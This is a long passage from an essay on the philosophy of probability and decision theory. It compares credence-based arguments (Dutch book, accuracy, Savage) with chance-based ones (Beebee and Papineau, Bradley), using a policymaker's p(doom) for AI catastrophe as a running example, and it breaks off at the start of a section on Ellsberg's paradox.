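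The accuracy argument is based on how far a person's credences are from the truth, rather than on bets. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the sum of the squared distances, so a lower score is better.

| Credences | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |
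| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 do better by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. She can therefore tell, before learning anything about the event, that her own credences are further from the truth. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) credits this line of argument to James Joyce (1998) and Richard Pettigrew (2016).

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that the example generalizes. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case. No other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. The theorem covers all continuous scoring rules that are "proper", meaning that someone with a credence of 0.3 expects the lowest penalty from announcing 0.3. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends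 the result to rules that do not add up a separate penalty for each proposition.

The argument depends on using a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, rather than its square, credences of 0.3 in an event and 0.8 in its negation would score 1.5 if the event happened and 0.5 if it did not. For every pair of credences, the two penalties would add up to 2, so no other pair could do better in both cases. But plain distance is a strange measure of accuracy, because someone with a credence of 0.3 would expect the lowest penalty from announcing 0, and so would have a reason to move away from her own opinion.

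The accuracy argument has an advantage over the Dutch book argument when applied to human extinction. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a credence in that proposition can still be more or less accurate.

### Measuring a credence with a raffle

The examples so far have assumed credences of 0.3 and 0.8 without saying where they come from. A reference lottery, like the 100-ticket raffle in the dry summer example, can measure a person's credence in an event. An experimenter varies the number of winning tickets until the person is indifferent between having the prize depend on the raffle and having it depend on the event. If that happens at 30 winning tickets, her credence in the event is 0.3.

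We infer her credence of 0.3 in two steps. First, because the prize is the same, her indifference shows that she finds the event exactly as probable as a winning ticket. Second, she knows that the chance of a winning ticket is 30% and has no inside information about the draw, so by the principal principle her credence in a winning ticket should be 0.3. The measurement could fail without the second step, because if she superstitiously had a credence of 0.9 that one of those 30 tickets would win, her indifference would show a credence of 0.9 in the event as well.

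The principal principle applies only to the raffle, which has a known chance. The event compared with the raffle doesn't need one, so it might be an election result, a digit of pi or an AI catastrophe. Harper, Chow and Murray (2012), in *Bayesian chance*, use Lewis's principle in this way to defend the statistician Howard Raiffa's use of reference lotteries to represent degrees of belief.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann built a roulette wheel with known chances into the foundations of decision theory. In their framework, an act leads to a spin of such a wheel in each state of the world, while the states have only subjective probabilities. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) suggests that their approach became the most popular alternative to Savage's because it works with finitely many states and has much easier proofs.

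Objective chances are convenient here but not necessary. In Neth's sketch of Savage's proof, the person divides the possibilities into n parts that she considers equally probable. She then counts the largest number of parts that, taken together, she considers no more probable than the event. The count might be 3 with 10 parts, 31 with 100 and 314 with 1,000. The fractions 0.3, 0.31 and 0.314 approach her credence as n grows. She needs only to judge the parts equally probable, and that judgment doesn't have to be based on objective chances.

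A prize for betting correctly on extinction would be worthless, so an interviewer can leave out the prize and ask someone which of two events she thinks is more probable. Suppose she thinks an AI catastrophe is less probable than drawing one of 20 marked tickets from a box of 100, but more probable than drawing one of 5 marked tickets from the same size box. Her credence is then between 5% and 20%, and further questions may narrow the range. Savage could not have accepted this method, because he regarded such comparisons as nothing more than preferences between bets, but it is open to anyone who takes them to be real psychological states.

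### Coherence permits 0.02 as readily as 0.2

A forecaster with a credence of 0.02 in AI catastrophe and 0.98 in its negation is coherent, and so is one with credences of 0.2 and 0.8. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from betting against either forecaster, and no other set of credences is sure to be more accurate than either forecaster's.

They may still need to act differently. Suppose the minister's safety test would remove only one fiftieth of the probability of catastrophe. Its expected benefit is then her credence times 500/50, or ten times her credence. With a credence of 0.2 the benefit is 2, which is more than the cost of 1, but with 0.02 it is only 0.2. Under Savage's theory, either decision is rational if it fits her credence, but the theory doesn't determine which credence she should have.

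Subjective Bayesians usually reply that evidence will bring people's credences together. Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 0.02 in catastrophe and another has 0.2, and both learn something ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Their credences rise to 0.17 and 0.71. After three independent findings of that strength, they are at 0.95 and above 0.99. Theorems showing this kind of convergence hold under certain conditions, as Neth notes, and many of them need a stronger additivity axiom than Savage was willing to require. They also assume that people get enough evidence and interpret it in the same way. Forecasters who disagree about AI often disagree about what a given experiment or incident shows, so their credences can stay far apart for a long time.

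In one of the statistical models in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025), the subjective Bayesian's estimate is slightly more precise than a rival method's if her prior assumptions hold, but badly biased if they do not.

The objection is right that coherence alone does not make a credence reasonable, but it does not follow that a person should stop acting on her credences. Logic does not determine which premises to believe either, and people still have to reason from the premises they accept. A defender who gives this answer, however, concedes that Savage's theorem alone cannot support any particular p(doom).

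### A theorem that gives no advice

Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Neth argues that the instruction to maximise expected utility is therefore useless to her, and that it is also useless to an agent whose preferences violate the axioms. The theorem does not give the second agent a probability function, so she cannot work out which act has the highest expected utility.

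Some philosophers accept that the only advice is to obey the axioms. Neth has no decisive argument against this view, but thinks it makes decision theory largely irrelevant to real people, who are almost certain to violate some axiom. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, subjects chose between two lotteries. The first gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The second gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. Most subjects chose the first, but the second is better, because it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to pay at least $14 or at least $96. The subjects were confused about the lotteries, but it would be odd to conclude that they had no credences.

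Neth's remedy is to measure credences using only the simplest bets, in which a person gets one prize if an event happens and a worse prize if it does not. The axioms require that she can always say which of two events she would rather bet on, and that these preferences are transitive and do not depend on the size of the prizes. She must value a bet no more than getting its better prize for certain, and no less than getting its worse prize for certain. If she would rather bet on X than on Y, she must also prefer betting on "X or Z" to betting on "Y or Z" when Z is incompatible with both. Together with Savage's assumption that possibilities can be finely divided, these axioms determine a unique probability function. They do not constrain her preferences about more complicated acts.

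Suppose Ann is about to draw a marble from an urn containing red, yellow and black marbles. She would rather win a dollar if it is red than if it is black, so she thinks red more probable. She then has to choose between two bets. Both pay $2 on yellow, but the first also pays $1 on red and the second also pays $1 on black. Ann may have no preference, or may even prefer the second. An adviser can tell her to take the first, since she thinks it more likely to pay at least $1 and equally likely to pay $2. This advice is worth giving because she could fail to follow it.

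The remedy meets the objection, but it supports less than the first position claims. Neth's axioms show that a person can have credences without maximising expected utility, and Neth leaves open whether that person should maximise it or follow a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The axioms also assume that the person can compare any two events, which a defender of imprecise credence would deny. Neth grants that someone might have opinions about life on Mars and about tomorrow's rain without any opinion about which is more probable, and the theory is not meant for such a person.

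### Small worlds

Savage meant people to apply his theory to what he called small worlds, simplified models that ignore most distinctions between possible states, rather than to every possibility at once. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The model has two states, a good egg and a rotten one, and each act has a definite outcome in each. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

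Savage knew that "a six-egg omelette" is itself a gamble, because its value depends on who comes to breakfast and whether anyone drops the pan. He thought it ridiculous to demand that a person consider every policy for her whole life before acting, but admitted that he could give no exact rule for how small a small world should be.

The minister's decision is harder to divide into states than the omelette decision. Her two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, cover every possibility, but "no catastrophe" includes both a future in which AI cures most diseases and one in which a few companies control the world economy. She cannot give it a single utility without first thinking about how probable these futures are. Her test might also change the behaviour of other companies and governments in ways she has not thought of. If she divides the possibilities more finely, her decision may change.

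This is a good reason for her to try several models and to distrust a recommendation that changes from one to the next. It is a weaker objection to using credences, because someone who used only chances, or a set of probability functions, would also have to decide which outcomes to distinguish and how to value them. Savage's restriction means that his theorem does not guarantee that her simplified calculation is a good guide, but the restriction does not provide an alternative.

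### Masrani's attack

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, objects to assigning credences at all. In *The Credence Assumption*, he argues that Dutch book and accuracy arguments rest on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that any measure of belief that satisfies three assumptions is equivalent to a probability measure. The first, which Masrani calls the credence assumption, is that for every proposition there is a real number that measures how strongly a person believes it. He points out that no law of nature forces anyone to make this assumption, and that the supposed laws of rationality don't apply to someone who doesn't make it.

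He is right that a Dutch book cannot show that people must have numerical credences. The person who lost 10 cents had already put prices on both tickets, and the argument showed only that those prices were inconsistent. The Brier score, likewise, can be calculated only for numerical credences. But neither argument uses Cox's theorem, since de Finetti's result is about prices and the accuracy theorem is about penalties.

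Savage's theorem is harder for Masrani to avoid, because it derives numerical credences from preferences instead of assuming them. He would have to reject the assumption that a person can compare any two acts, or at least any two simple bets, and he does seem to reject it. In *Is p doom meaningful*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he refused to say whether the probability of human extinction within a century was more than one in a million, and objected that numbers encourage comparisons between things that nobody should compare.

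Yet in the same debate Masrani offered comparisons instead of a number. He put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. When Shapira asked whether humanity was crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one, Masrani said that he did not expect it to collapse. He agreed that he would not have called it solid on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Savage and Neth build credences from judgments like these, that one thing is more believable than another, or more believable at one time than at another. If Masrani also compared AI doom with drawing a particular ticket from a raffle, that would put a limit on his credence. He can consistently refuse, but then he disagrees with Savage about how many comparisons a rational person must make, and he has less reason to call the numbers meaningless.

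Masrani's other main argument is that credences lead to paradoxes. His example in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* is the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, she wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, and adding the results gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In that order, the series adds up to about 0.69. But rearranging the terms can make it add up to any number, and nothing about the game favours one order over another, so the game has no expected value. If a person gives even a tiny probability to playing it after ordering pizza, then ordering pizza has no expected value either, and she cannot use expected utility theory to choose between pizza and Chinese food.

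Commenters on *A sequence against strong longtermism*, where Masrani collected his posts, suggested several repairs. One was to use stochastic dominance when expected values fail, preferring an option if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. Another was to compare options by what they deliver before the troublesome game begins. If a person prefers pizza to Chinese food and the same game follows both, they should order the pizza. A commenter also said that infinity is an unsolved problem that probably affects many other decision theories. In an earlier exchange with Masrani about population ethics, *Mauricio first response* similarly argued that impossibility theorems show that a set of attractive assumptions cannot all be true, but not which one to give up.

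These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Savage has a more direct answer, since his full set of axioms implies that utility has an upper and a lower limit. With such limits, every act has an expected utility, and the Pasadena game cannot arise. The drawback is that beyond some point additional good outcomes add almost no utility, which many people find hard to accept when the outcomes are human lives. This drawback matters more than the pizza example for a decision about whether humanity survives this century.

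Other critics objected to Masrani's claim that expectations about the future are undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. They replied that the same reasoning would rule out everyday probabilities. Max Daniel said it would mean he could not have a probability distribution over the number of guests at his Christmas party, and Elliott Thornley said it would mean nobody could give a die a 1/6 probability of landing on 1. Masrani responded that probability is a tool. People assign 1/6 to the die because doing so is useful, and they might choose other numbers if the die fell in sand. He argued that anyone who uses the tool on the distant future has to show that it works there, and he does not think anyone can do that without data or a physical theory.

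Instead of a decision rule, Masrani recommends what people do when they make important decisions, which is to talk, take advice, propose new options and criticise them. Expected utility theory does have a gap here, since it ranks options but does not produce new ones. A minister who spends a month looking for a cheaper safety test may do more good than one who spends it refining her p(doom). But she eventually has to choose, and if one adviser fears a catastrophe and another thinks the fear is silly, she has to decide how much weight to give each, which is very close to forming a credence.

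## The case that chance is the proper guide to action

A person may have coherent credences and choose the act with the highest expected utility by them, but still choose badly because her credences are far from the chances. Mellor (1982), in *Chance and Degrees of Belief*, and Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, argued that coherence is not enough, because an act based on inaccurate probabilities may fail to maximise expected benefit.

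Beebee and Papineau's example is Betty, who has ordinary beliefs about coins except that she believes to degree 0.9 that any coin will land heads. Suppose she stakes £5 against £1 on heads. By her own credence she expects to gain 40p, since 0.9 × £1 − 0.1 × £5 = £0.40. If the chance of heads is one half, the expected result is a loss of £2, which makes it a terrible bet. Yet her credences in heads and tails add up to 1, so she is coherent. She need not have any false beliefs either, because a credence of 0.9 in heads is not the same as a belief that the chance of heads is 0.9.

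A subjectivist who accepts the principal principle can explain part of what is wrong with Betty's bet. If she thinks coins are fair, her credence in heads should be 0.5. But if she is convinced that every coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, she obeys the principle and her bet is no better. For Beebee and Papineau, the fault in both cases is that her credence does not match the objective probability. They distinguish the credences that are right to act on from those a person's evidence supports. They point out that a smoker who wants to avoid cancer would be right to give up even if she had never heard that smoking causes it.

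In *The Matter of Chance* (1971), Mellor had already defined chance in terms of belief. He treated the chance of heads as a property of the coin toss, defined by the degree of belief in heads that someone who knew that chance would have. He applied the account to radioactive decay and to the way the risk of death rises with age.

### Probability relative to what the agent knows

Beebee and Papineau reject two views about the right credence in an event. The first is that it is 1 if the event is going to happen and 0 if it is not. They reject this because, if the future is not fully determined, even someone who knew every law of nature and everything about the present could not follow it. The second is that the right credence is the event's chance, in Lewis's sense, at the moment of decision.

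Suppose Alma offers a bet that pays £2 if a coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. A bettor who cares only about the money should accept if the probability of heads is above one third. Alma tosses a fair coin and covers it with her hand. Since the coin has landed, the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1. Yet a bettor who hasn't seen the coin should still use a probability of 0.5, which gives an expected gain of 50p.

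In another version, a machine makes one of two devices with equal probability. Device A prints "heads" with a chance of 0.8, and device B with a chance of 0.2. The bettor knows how the machine works but not which device is in front of her. She should use 0.5 as her probability of "heads", even though the present chance is either 0.8 or 0.2.

Beebee and Papineau conclude that the right credence in an outcome is its objective probability relative to what the agent knows about the set-up, which they call the relative principle. It depends on probabilistic laws of the form "the probability of an A being a B is p", many of which people learn from statistics. For the covered coin, the law is that a fair coin hidden under a hand has a probability of 0.5 of being heads. Lewis's chances are the special case in which the description of the set-up includes everything relevant to the outcome.

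The obvious objection to accepting Alma's bet is that the device may be a B, in which case the bet has an expected loss of 40p by the present chances, while declining it loses nothing. Beebee and Papineau reply by imagining Dorinda, who gets the same offer on a device that she knows has exactly a 0.5 chance of printing "heads". Nobody would have a reason to prefer Dorinda's bet to Alma's, since both have an expected gain of 50p. If Alma should worry that her device might be a B, Dorinda should worry equally that hers might print "tails".

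It would still be better to find out which device it is before betting. The bettor would then accept on an A, for an expected gain of £1.40, and decline on a B. Before she finds out, that plan is worth 70p, compared with 50p for betting without looking. The extra 20p comes from a calculation with relative probabilities, so the value of learning the present chance is no objection to using them. (She should also ask why Alma is offering such generous odds. If people who offer such bets usually know which device it is, then the offer is itself part of what she knows, and the relative probability of "heads" may be well below 0.5.)

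Lewis's principle can also recommend 0.5 in the machine case. As Beebee and Papineau acknowledge, the principle applies to chances at any time, and before the machine ran, the chance that its device would print "heads" was 0.5 (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2).

The relative principle does not cover every decision. Suppose someone knows only that a black box makes coins. Coin-making black boxes are too varied for there to be a law about them, so Beebee and Papineau accept that there is no right credence that the box's next coin will land heads.

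### The probabilities an agent has

A subjectivist can reply that a person has only her own probabilities to act on. If Betty sincerely follows the advice to act on the accurate probability of heads, she will act on 0.9. Even the relative principle can require a credence that the agent cannot identify. Someone who knows which machine made the device, but not how often it makes each kind, may have no way to tell that the relative probability is 0.5.

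*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces decision theory with the miners problem. Water is rising around ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts. A rescuer doesn't know which, and has enough sandbags to block only one. All ten live if she blocks the shaft they are in, and all ten die if she blocks the other. In the usual version, one miner dies if she blocks neither.

The miners are already in one of the shafts, so the chance that they are in shaft A is 0 or 1, and the best act by the chances is to block the shaft they are in. The rescuer knows this, but she doesn't know which shaft that is. If her credence that they are in shaft A is p, blocking that shaft saves 10p miners in expectation, whereas blocking neither saves nine for certain. She should block shaft A only if p is above 0.9. If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, she should leave both shafts open, even though she is certain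 that this is not the best act by the chances.

Beebee and Papineau can avoid this result if, relative to what the rescuer knows, there is a probability that the miners are in shaft A. But her evidence may be a half-remembered shift rota and a noise that could have come from either shaft, and a probabilistic law is unlikely to cover such evidence. Like the person with the black box, she would then have no right credence to act on, yet leaving both shafts open would still be the sensible thing to do.

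The subjectivist's reply does not refute the criticism of Betty, since her bet is bad whether or not she can tell. But it shows that a standard for judging acts may not be enough to choose an act. Beebee and Papineau acknowledge that their principle applies to people who cannot follow it, and they leave aside most questions about what such people should do.

### Choosing by known chances

Richard Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* starts with the easier case of an agent who is sure what the chances are. She must bet either that next month's rainfall will exceed 5 mm or that it will not. Each bet costs $5 and pays $10 if she wins. If the chance of more than 5 mm is above one half, she should take the first bet, because she gains or loses $5 either way and the first bet gives her the better chance of gaining.

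Bradley's principle, Choice from Chance, generalizes this reasoning. Let A and A* be two acts with the same two possible outcomes, a good one, G, and a bad one, B. If the agent is certain that the chances are given by ch, then:

A is at least as choiceworthy as A* if and only if ch(G | A) ≥ ch(G | A*)

The principle requires an agent's choices to fit her own judgments about chance, so it cannot require her to use a probability she knows nothing about, whereas Beebee and Papineau's principle may. For the same reason, Betty does not violate it if she is convinced that every coin is biased towards heads. Bradley thinks a version about the true chances is also correct, but does not use it in the argument.

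Bradley bases Choice from Chance on two ideas. One is that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one. The other is that the chance of an outcome given an act measures how effective the act is at bringing it about. If someone's chance of being eaten by a shark, given that she swims after dark, is 0.01%, she gives herself that chance by deciding to swim after dark.

### From choices to credences

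Bradley then argues that the rule for choices yields the rule for credences. The argument needs one more assumption, Expectationalism, which is that an act is as choiceworthy as its expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it:

worth of A = Σ V(Cᵢ) × P_A(Cᵢ)

Here the Cᵢ are the possible outcomes, grouped by how good they are, and V(Cᵢ) is the value of each. P_A(Cᵢ) is the agent's credence in Cᵢ on the supposition that she does A. Evidential decision theorists take this to be her ordinary conditional credence in Cᵢ given A, so being a sign of something good counts in an act's favour. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would help bring about. Bradley leaves the choice open so that both groups can accept the assumption.

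The derivation uses simple bets:

1. Let winning have a value of 1 and losing a value of 0. A bet on an event E wins if E happens and loses if it does not, and taking the bet has no effect on E.
2. The agent is sure of the chances, and her chance of winning a bet on E is the chance of E. So by Choice from Chance, she should prefer betting on E to betting on another event F exactly when E has the higher chance.
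3. By Expectationalism, the bet on E is worth 1 × P(E) + 0 × (1 − P(E)), which is just P(E). So she should prefer it to the bet on F exactly when she has a higher credence in E.
4. Both requirements hold together only if her credences rank events in the same order as the chances do.
5. If she can divide the possibilities into n parts with equal chances, her credences in the parts must also be equal. As in Savage's proof, making n larger pins down her credence in any event, and it has to equal the event's chance.

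The result is Credence from Chance, Bradley's version of Lewis's principle. If an agent were sure that the chance of rain was 0.6 but had a credence of only 0.4 in rain, Choice from Chance would require her to bet on rain and Expectationalism would require her to bet against it, so she could not obey both.

The argument can be extended to P_A(C), her credence in C on the supposition that she does A. When she is sure of the chances, this must equal ch(C | A), the chance of C given A. The worth of an act is then the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its chance given the act. She should therefore prefer an option that stochastically dominates another, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some.

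Bradley illustrates dominance with an urn containing 1 red ball, 10 black and 89 white. Two lottery tickets each pay $1,000 if someone draws the red ball. The first also pays $10 for a black ball, and the second also pays $10 for a white ball. The chance of winning at least $1,000 is 0.01 with either ticket, but the chance of winning at least $10 is 0.11 with the first and 0.90 with the second.

The value of a ticket is the value of winning nothing, plus the value of the step from nothing to $10 times the chance of winning at least $10, plus the value of the step from $10 to $1,000 times the chance of winning $1,000. The second ticket has a higher chance of the first step and the same chance of the second, so it is worth more however large the steps are. If value is proportional to money, the tickets are worth $11 and $18.90. The same calculation works for any list of outcomes, so an option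 that dominates another always has the higher expected value. Choice from Chance is the special case of dominance with only two outcomes, so the two principles are equivalent given Expectationalism.

One of Bradley's own examples is less successful. An epidemic will infect 80% of a population, and 10% will die. A vaccine prevents infection but has a 15% risk of side effects that are worse than the disease is for people who survive it. Bradley offers vaccination as the dominant choice. If the 10% is the share of infected people who die, the chances of doing at least this well are:

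| Outcome, best first | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| No infection or side effects | 85% | 20% |
| Infected but survives | 85% | 92% |
| Side effects | 100% | 92% |
| Death | 100% | 100% |

An unvaccinated person has the better chance of doing at least as well as an infected survivor, so neither option dominates. (If 10% of the whole population dies, the 92% becomes 90%, and the conclusion is the same.) People should still get vaccinated, because death is so much worse than the side effects. Dominance can't capture that reason, since it depends only on which outcomes are better than others, not on how much better they are. The same limit applies to most precautions against catastrophe, which involve accepting a small, certain loss to reduce the chance of something much worse.

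### Why the derivation does not run backwards

Lewis thought the principal principle captured everything we know about chance. Bradley disagrees, because a person whose credences match the chances may still not choose according to those chances.

Suppose a woman who may have inherited a fatal disease has to choose between becoming an academic and becoming an athlete, and people with the disease more often become academics. In this version of Robert Nozick's example, she cares only about living a long time. If chances were just frequencies, her chance of a long life would be lower given that she became an academic, and her conditional credences could match these chances. But her career cannot affect what she has inherited, so a causal decision theorist would be indifferent between the two. Under Choice from Chance, she would have to become an athlete, so if she were indifferent she would violate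 that principle even though her credences obeyed Credence from Chance.

A principle that Bradley calls Distribution ranks acts by how desirable it is to face the chances of outcomes that they produce. Given Expectationalism, Choice from Chance is equivalent to Distribution and Credence from Chance together.

Bradley would not advise the woman to choose a running career. Whether she has the disease is already settled when she chooses, so her chance of a long life is the same in either career. The frequencies are therefore not her chances. Bradley takes this as a reason to reject typical frequency accounts of chance, and typical versions of Lewis's account, where they conflict with Choice from Chance.

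The converse does hold for an evidential decision theorist. She already uses conditional credences to choose, so Credence from Chance is enough for her. Bradley also proves that Choice from Chance follows from Expectationalism and the rule that P_A(C) should equal the known chance of C given A. That rule looks like a requirement on belief, but Bradley responds that Expectationalism already includes part of the preference for a higher chance of a good outcome. That may be right, but then much of the argument's practical content is in its first assumption.

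### The oracle and the armour

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a counterexample to Choice from Chance. A soldier about to go into battle has a higher chance of surviving if he wears armour. An infallible oracle tells him that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. It looks as though he should leave the armour behind, but Choice from Chance seems to require him to wear it.

Bradley denies that the armour still gives the soldier the better chance. If the oracle has made the soldier certain that he will not survive in armour, he cannot consistently think that he has any chance of surviving in it, so by Choice from Chance he should leave it off. The example works only if the oracle knows something that the present chances do not reflect. Bradley finds such cases unacceptable, but concedes that if they are possible, rationality will sometimes conflict with Choice from Chance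 and with every mainstream theory of choice under known risks.

Someone who thinks that chances depend only on the past and the laws of nature could say instead that the armour does improve the soldier's chances, but that he should ignore those chances. Lewis treated the witness who had already seen the coin land in the same way. On either account, chances should guide an agent's choices only when they reflect all the relevant information she has.

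### Whether a chance has value in itself

A man gets home and finds that one of his car's wheels is so loose that only luck prevented a terrible accident on the motorway. Economists and decision theorists usually hold that running the risk was not bad for him, given that nothing happened. This is an instance of chance neutrality, the thesis that once an event has happened or failed to happen, its earlier chance makes no difference to value. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) proved that anyone who accepts chance neutrality and the principal principle must also accept linearity, the thesis that a lottery is worth the sum of its prizes' values, each multiplied by its chance.

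Let L be the proposition that the possible outcomes A₁, A₂ and so on have chances α₁, α₂ and so on. The proof has three steps:

1. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of L is the average desirability of the ways in which it could turn out, weighted by credence: V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L) × P(Aᵢ | L).
2. By the principal principle, the agent's credence in each outcome given L is its chance, so V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L) × αᵢ.
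3. By chance neutrality, an outcome is worth the same whatever its chance was, so V(Aᵢ and L) = V(Aᵢ), and V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ) × αᵢ.

The last equation is linearity. If rationality does not require linearity, it cannot require both the principal principle and chance neutrality. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the principal principle and give up chance neutrality, because violating the principal principle can lead someone to choose the worse of two lotteries. If Alice knows that one lottery has a 0.3 chance of paying $100 and another has a 0.2 chance, but her credence is 0.2 that the first will pay and 0.3 that the second will, she will choose the second.

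Their main argument against linearity uses a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose a person would turn down an even bet of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she was. Under linearity, the only possible explanation is that extra dollars are worth less to her as she gets richer. If each dollar is worth no more than the one before it, the eleventh dollar she might gain must be worth at most 10/11 as much as the first of the ten she might lose. The same reasoning applies if she is $21 richer, so the 32nd extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much as the eleventh. Repeating this shows that the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, as much as the first of the ten she might lose.

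If the value of extra money falls this quickly, the consequences are absurd. Someone who at every level of wealth turns down an even bet of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even bet of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Perhaps few people would turn down the small bet however rich they were, but Stefánsson and Bradley have a version that doesn't require this. A person who turns down an even bet of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $300,000 must, when she has $290,000, turn down an even bet of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. They think it is rational to turn down the first bet and accept the second. A defender of linearity could reply that turning down the small bet was the mistake, so the argument depends on how reasonable that caution seems.

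If chance neutrality is false, the person may turn down the small bet because of how she feels about the chances themselves, and money can keep much more of its value to her as she gets richer. In *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017), Stefánsson and Bradley develop this into a theory in which utility applies to chances as well as to ordinary outcomes. They use an example from Bengt Hansson to show that valuing each extra unit of a good less is a different attitude from disliking risk. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and refuses to swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. He refuses because a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him, not because he objects to risk.

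### The climber and the watch

People can value a chance itself. Ann, an experienced mountain climber, doesn't want to die or be injured, but she values a climb partly because she has to face those risks. She thinks a climb is foolish if it's too dangerous and hardly worth doing if it involves no danger. She considers reaching the summit safely after a dangerous climb better than reaching it when safety was guaranteed, which chance neutrality rules out.

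In the other example, Bob's father has a spare watch and says he will give it to Bob's sibling. Bob is outraged, though he does not particularly want the watch. His father decides to toss a coin for it, and Bob is satisfied. Suppose Bob values both getting the watch and losing it in a fair toss at 0, but values never having had a chance of it at −5. His credence that he will win the toss is 0.5, as the principal principle requires, and the toss is worth 0 to him. He ends up without the watch whether he loses the toss or his father simply gives it to his sibling, but only the second outcome is bad for him.

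A defender of chance neutrality might say that Ann values the excitement and the respect of other climbers, and Bob wants equal treatment, so neither values the chance itself. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that Ann would value a simulated climb much less, even if it were just as exciting, and that she wants respect only for facing real risks. For Bob, having a chance of getting the watch is part of being treated equally.

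Another reply, following a strategy of the philosopher John Broome, is to redescribe the outcomes. Bob's two ways of ending up without the watch become "no watch, fairly treated" and "no watch, unfairly treated". Because these are different outcomes, they can differ in value without violating chance neutrality. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that this works formally, but the outcomes differ only because Bob had a chance in one and not in the other. They therefore think the redescription keeps the wording of chance neutrality but gives up the idea behind it. If people could redescribe outcomes whenever a principle seemed to fail, no preference could violate a principle of rationality.

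The two approaches give Bob the same advice, so the dispute matters more for theory than for practice. Redescription makes it harder to measure utility with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern do. "No watch after a fair toss" already includes a particular chance, so it is hard to make sense of it as a prize in a lottery with a different chance. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid the problem by openly treating chances as things people care about. Bradley has used the same idea to defend the preferences in Ellsberg's objection to Savage.

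### When there is no chance to follow

Bradley's Choice from Chance and the 2015 theorem support using chances when an agent knows them, but neither provides an alternative to acting on credences. Expectationalism ranks acts by a credence-weighted average. The first step of the 2015 proof assumes that a lottery's value is the same kind of average, so the proof cannot justify such averaging to someone who doubts it. Stefánsson and Bradley reject linearity for chances but accept it for credences.

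The final section of *Chance as a Guide to Life* makes the role of credence explicit. Let D(A, ch) be the expected utility that act A would have if the chances were given by ch. When the agent is unsure of the chances, Bradley's formula for the worth of A is:

worth of A = Σ P_A(the chances given A are chⱼ) × D(A, chⱼ)

The terms D(A, chⱼ) depend on chances, but they are weighted by credences. Take the minister's original decision about a fully effective safety test, with a loss of 1 for the delay and 500 for a catastrophe. Suppose she is 90% confident that the chance of catastrophe without the test is 1 in 1,000, and gives the other 10% to its being 1 in 50. Refusing the test has an expected loss of 0.5 on the first hypothesis and 10 on the second. The weighted average is 0.45 + 1, or 1.45, which exceeds the loss of 1 from the delay, so she should require the test even though she is 90%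 confident that refusing has the lower expected loss given the true chance. If she acted only on the more probable hypothesis, she would refuse.

Bradley's formula sums over hypotheses about what the chances are, so it has no term for the possibility that a catastrophe has no objective chance, not even zero. D(A, ch) makes sense only if every relevant outcome has a chance. If the minister gives some credence to there being no such chance, then under Expectationalism she must include that possibility, using her own credence in a catastrophe on the supposition that it has no chance. If she is certain that it has none, she has only that credence to use. This follows from Expectationalism, without any support from Choice from Chance.

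Mellor's argument and Beebee and Papineau's do not cover this case either. They object that Betty's credence differs from an objective probability. If AI catastrophe has neither a chance nor an objective probability relative to what the minister knows, they cannot make the same objection to a credence of 0.2 or 0.002. Nor can they say that the minister ought to act as if the probability were zero, because zero would be just as ungrounded.

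Stochastic dominance cannot rank the options when there are no chances to compare. Comparing them state by state does not rank them either, because the test is better if a catastrophe would otherwise happen and refusing is better if it would not. A defender of chance who wants to advise her against using her credences therefore needs another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and would have to argue for that rule separately.

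## The case for ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who acts on her credences has one probability for each event, and so does someone who acts on known chances. Daniel Ellsberg's objection to Savage was that sensible people often make choices that no single probability can explain. He described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. People choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

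| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
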